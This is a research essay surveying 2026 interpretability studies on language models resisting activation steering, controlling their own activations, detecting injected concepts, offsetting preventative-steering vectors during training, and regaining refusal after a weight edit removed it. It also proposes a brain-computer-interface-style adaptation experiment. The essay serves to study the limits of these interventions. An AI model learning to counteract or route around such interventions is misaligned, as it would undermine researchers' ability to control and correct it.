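McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, prompted five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards an unrelated topic. To steer a model, they added the direction of a randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder feature to its activations at every generated token, excluding features that the prompt activated. For each feature, they chose a strength at which the first attempt averaged 30 points out of 100. A language-model judge split each response at phrases that marked a fresh start, such as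 "wait, that's not right", and scored the attempts separately. The team counted a response as steering resistance if the last attempt scored higher than the first.

In one case, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation. The score rose from 0 for the first attempt to 75 for the second, which still mentioned a law of optics.

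Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. About half of these restarts improved the answer, which gives a resistance rate of 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, stayed below 1%. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart, so the steering caused the restarts. The study does not show whether Llama 3.3 70B's higher rate comes from its size, design or training. The judge counted only announced restarts, so the smaller models may sometimes have returned to the topic without announcing it.

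Resistance was most common slightly below the calibrated strength. Weaker pushes left little to correct, and stronger ones made the text repetitive. Telling the model to stop and get back on track whenever its answer went off topic raised the resistance rate to 14.8%, mainly because the model restarted more often.

McKenzie and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that contribute by comparing its activations when its answers followed the right question and when they followed a wrong one. They selected 26 features that differed between the two cases. Setting all 26 to zero during steering cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and resistance from 3.8% to 2.8%, but hardly changed the quality of first attempts. When they zeroed random features with similar activity instead, resistance was 4.2%. So the 26 features help produce restarts, but most restarts happen without them. Only about half of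 the 26 features were more active on off-topic text, so they are not all off-topic detectors.

The model might restart because it detects the steering or because it reads its own off-topic text. To separate these explanations, the team copied the beginnings of steered answers into runs without steering. The model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of these runs, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. In matched runs with steering, it restarted in 2–3% of cases, and about 50% of the restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes restarts rarer and less likely to improve the answer.

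A second control examined why answers stay on topic after a restart, even though the push continues. The team scored only the continuation, for 447 episodes of resistance:

| Text scored, all with steering on | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| Answer with no opening supplied | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic opening written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

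Having on-topic text to continue explains about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from the wording of the correction or from internal mechanisms triggered by the restart. Selection could also contribute, because they count an episode as resistance only if the restart raised the score. The last row therefore contains only successes, while the second row includes whatever the model wrote.

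This recovery depends on the text, unlike the passive correction of a displaced activation by later layers. It is a little like a monkey seeing the cursor drift and steering it back. But the recovery doesn't change the model's weights, so nothing carries over to a new conversation.

### Shifting activity towards a label

The neurofeedback task of Ji-An and colleagues is closer to a BCI, because the researcher chooses how to read the activity but does not alter it. The model sees sentences labelled according to its own activations, then has to produce activations that would get a given label. To label a sentence, the researchers average its activations at one layer and project the average onto a chosen axis to get a score. If the average is (3, 1) and the axis is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 2.6. The label is 1 if the score is above the median for the dataset, and 0 otherwise. The model gets much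 poorer feedback than a monkey using a BCI. The monkey sees the cursor respond throughout hundreds of attempts, while the model sees labels for other sentences and gets one attempt.

One axis separated moral from immoral sentences, and the others were principal components, numbered from 1 (the most variance) to 512. Ji-An and colleagues measured control as the difference between the average scores for the two labels, divided by the spread of the scores. This division keeps control from looking weak just because activity varies little along an axis. Control was strongest along the moral axis, and generally stronger along components 1 to 8 than along components 32 to 512. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push activity along the moral axis beyond the usual range.

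Prompts aimed at one axis also moved activity along others. The team therefore divided the effect on the target axis by the average effect on all the axes they measured. This ratio was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512, so they estimate that the model can control between 32 and 128 dimensions. The estimate is rough because they tested no component between 32 and 128. The model also had limited ability to single out one direction, since activity along an early component usually moved less when prompts targeted that component than when they targeted other axes.

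The model's choice of words can explain much of this control. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* tested this by having one model write sentences while another model's activations determined the score. When scored on its own activations, Gemma 4 31B moved the score by 24 points on a 100-point scale over 20 turns, and Qwen3.5 27B moved it by 11. Both moved the score by similar amounts when it was based on other models' activations, so they apparently learned which sentences score well and needed no special access to their own activations.

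With the sentence fixed, the scores of the three models that showed any control differed by only 0.4 to 1.8 points between "raise the score" and "lower the score". *In-Context Neurofeedback* had found a significant difference in 45 of 120 such tests, always with a small effect. In its sentiment tests at the middle layer, the measured positivity rose over the session even when the feedback rewarded negativity, so a researcher who looked only at the tests that rewarded positivity could have mistaken the drift for learning.

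### Reporting an injected concept

A model that could detect a push could compensate for it more deliberately. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that researchers might inject a thought into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. Lindsey made the vector for a word by taking the activation after a request to talk about that word and subtracting the average activation for other words. A trial succeeded if the model coherently reported an injection and identified the concept, and did so before the word appeared in its answer. If the word had appeared first, the model could have inferred the injection from its own text.

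Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. It never reported an injection in the 100 trials without one. The vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" cannot explain the result.

The model most often succeeded in reporting an injection at steering strengths 2 and 4. At lower strengths, it usually denied that anything had happened. At higher strengths, the concept took over the answer (with "dust", the model described seeing a speck of dust) or the text became garbled. The model can therefore report or resist an injection only in a narrow range of strengths, between those with no visible effect and those that cause breakdown.

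Whether the model reported a vector depended on the vector's direction as well as its length. The model reported random vectors only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in just 9 of 100 trials. This agrees with the evidence that later layers respond less to many random directions than to directions the model uses.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) found similar signals in three open models, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The probabilities of possible answers carried information about the injection even when the sampled answer was that there had been none. With nine concepts, the probabilities carried up to 1.66 bits about which concept was injected. Perfect identification would require 3.17 bits if all nine were equally common. The study also describes evidence that models can detect an injection without identifying it, and that they cannot reliably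 distinguish it from a matched change to the prompt. They may be detecting something unusual rather than an edit to their activations.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can report which belief dominates internally, using labelled examples like those of Ji-An and colleagues. The researchers then injected activity for a competing belief without changing the text, and found that the internal state causally affected the report.

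A model that can report a push may not be able to cancel it. Lindsey also asked models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, and the word's representation grew stronger. When the models were told not to think about the word, its representation was weaker but still above baseline. Cancelling a vector that the researcher adds at every token may be even harder than suppressing a concept that the prompt mentions.

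### Training while the vector is on

McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic answers that went off topic and then recovered. Under steering, the fine-tuned model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise. The team did not steer the model during training, but named doing so as a next step.

Preventative steering, which Anthropic introduced in its 2025 work on persona vectors, combines steering with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on answers that express an unwanted trait normally teaches it that trait. To prevent this, researchers add a vector for the trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method by training Qwen 2.5 7B on "evil" answers. On a 100-point scale, the model's evil score after training was 91.7 without the vector and 33.3 with it.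 On milder data, the scores were 34.3 and 1.3, respectively.

The model may learn to offset the vector during training. For example, suppose the training answers require a value of 3 along the evil direction, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training raises the model's own contribution to 3. If the vector supplies 4, the model has to contribute −1 to fit the same answers, and that −1 remains when the researchers remove the vector. Training with a random vector similarly pushes the model to offset it along the random direction, but the model can still learn the 3 along the evil direction.

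The measurements fit this account. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues calculated which way each training example pushed the activations along the evil direction. Training pushed them further towards evil without the vector, but back when the vector was present. Training also pushed against a random vector of the same length, but the model still acquired 98% as much of the trait as it did without any vector.

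The offset is only part of the explanation. Forcing the training signal along the evil direction to be positive or negative changed how much of the trait the model learned, as expected. But deleting that part of the signal weakened the protection without removing it. The vector also interfered with learning that had nothing to do with evil. On a version of the data written entirely in capitals, a model trained without the vector used capitals 99.4% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a model trained with it.

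Removing the vector is like restoring the original decoder after a monkey has adapted to a new one, because in both cases any remaining compensation shows up as an after-effect. The team found a large after-effect in a model that was already evil. Its score after further training on the strongly evil data was 61.0 points lower when it had trained with the vector on than with it off.

Whether the model learns to oppose the vector depends on what training rewards. In preventative steering, the vector pushes the model past the behaviour in the training answers, so the model fits those answers better by opposing it. *VSPO* (2026) instead uses steering during reinforcement learning to vary the model's behaviour, with the aim of making the desired behaviour persist.

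### Getting around an edit

Training can also restore a behaviour without undoing the intervention that removed it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built the intervention into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. If d is a direction of length 1 associated with refusal, and W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the edited matrix is

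W′ = W − a·ddᵀW

With a = 1, the matrix's output no longer has any component along d. If d is (1, 0), for example, an output of (2, 3) becomes (0, 3). Three models received this full edit, and two received a partial one. On average, the models' refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%.

The team then fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary instructions and answers, of which only about 0.1% were refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%, although training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run. The updates acted on the refusal direction more than on random directions, but their pattern little resembled the weights that the edit had removed. Glass and colleagues conclude that the models learned to refuse through a different mechanism, which the team did not trace. Reinforcement learning on different data, which rewarded refusals less directly, left the rate at 7%.

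If a language model recovers a behaviour after an intervention, this is only weak evidence that it has cancelled the intervention, because it may be producing the behaviour through a pathway the intervention didn't affect. In a brain-computer interface, the experimenter can rule out this possibility because only the recorded neurons move the cursor.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares how quickly a language model learns to produce activity inside and outside its manifold. Ji-An and colleagues come closest, by comparing early and late principal components. But they fitted those components to activity from 600 sentences, which spans at most 599 dimensions around its average, so even component 512 lies inside the flat subspace of their data. They also had their models learn only from the prompt. They point out that updating the weights could solve the same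 task, but they did not try it.

Some evidence suggests that weight updates can shift a model's activations in arbitrary directions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained student models on the outputs of a steered model. Within 1,000 training steps, the students' activations had shifted in roughly the direction of the steering vector, even when that vector was random. But the students were not steered themselves, so the experiment did not test whether a model can adapt to an intervention. It also does not show whether directions outside the manifold take longer to learn.

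A direct test could insert a fixed linear map R between two layers:

h′ = Rh

The researcher would freeze the layers after R, so that they serve as the decoder, and train only the layers before R until the model regained its original performance. For the later layers to receive their usual input h, the earlier layers would have to produce R⁻¹h.

Suppose natural activations fill the plane (x, y, 0), and the later layers need to receive (1, 2, 0) after R is applied. If R swaps the first two coordinates, the earlier layers must produce (2, 1, 0), which lies in the plane. If R swaps the last two, they must produce (1, 0, 2), which lies outside it. Both swaps preserve length, so the size of the required activation would not explain a difference in learning.

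The loop formed by a model's activations for the days of the week would allow a finer comparison. If the loop were a perfect circle, adapting to a one-seventh turn would only require the model to produce the activation for a different day, as in the monkeys' reassociation. Adapting to a stretch of the loop's plane would require states in the plane but off the circle. Adapting to the replacement of the plane with one where activity barely varies would require states outside the flat subspace. The researcher would need many maps of each kind, matched for how much they initially harm performance.

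The training signal would matter too. In Feulner and Clopath's simulations, networks with a correct error signal learned both kinds of decoder equally well, and ordinary training gives every weight in a language model a correct error signal. The researcher should therefore also train models using only a reward for correct answers, which is closer to what the monkeys received. If a gap appeared only with the reward, the new patterns would be hard to find, and if it appeared with both signals, they would be harder to produce. In either case, the researcher would have to check that the earlier layers produced something close to R⁻¹h, because a model could recover its performance in another way without learning the required pattern.
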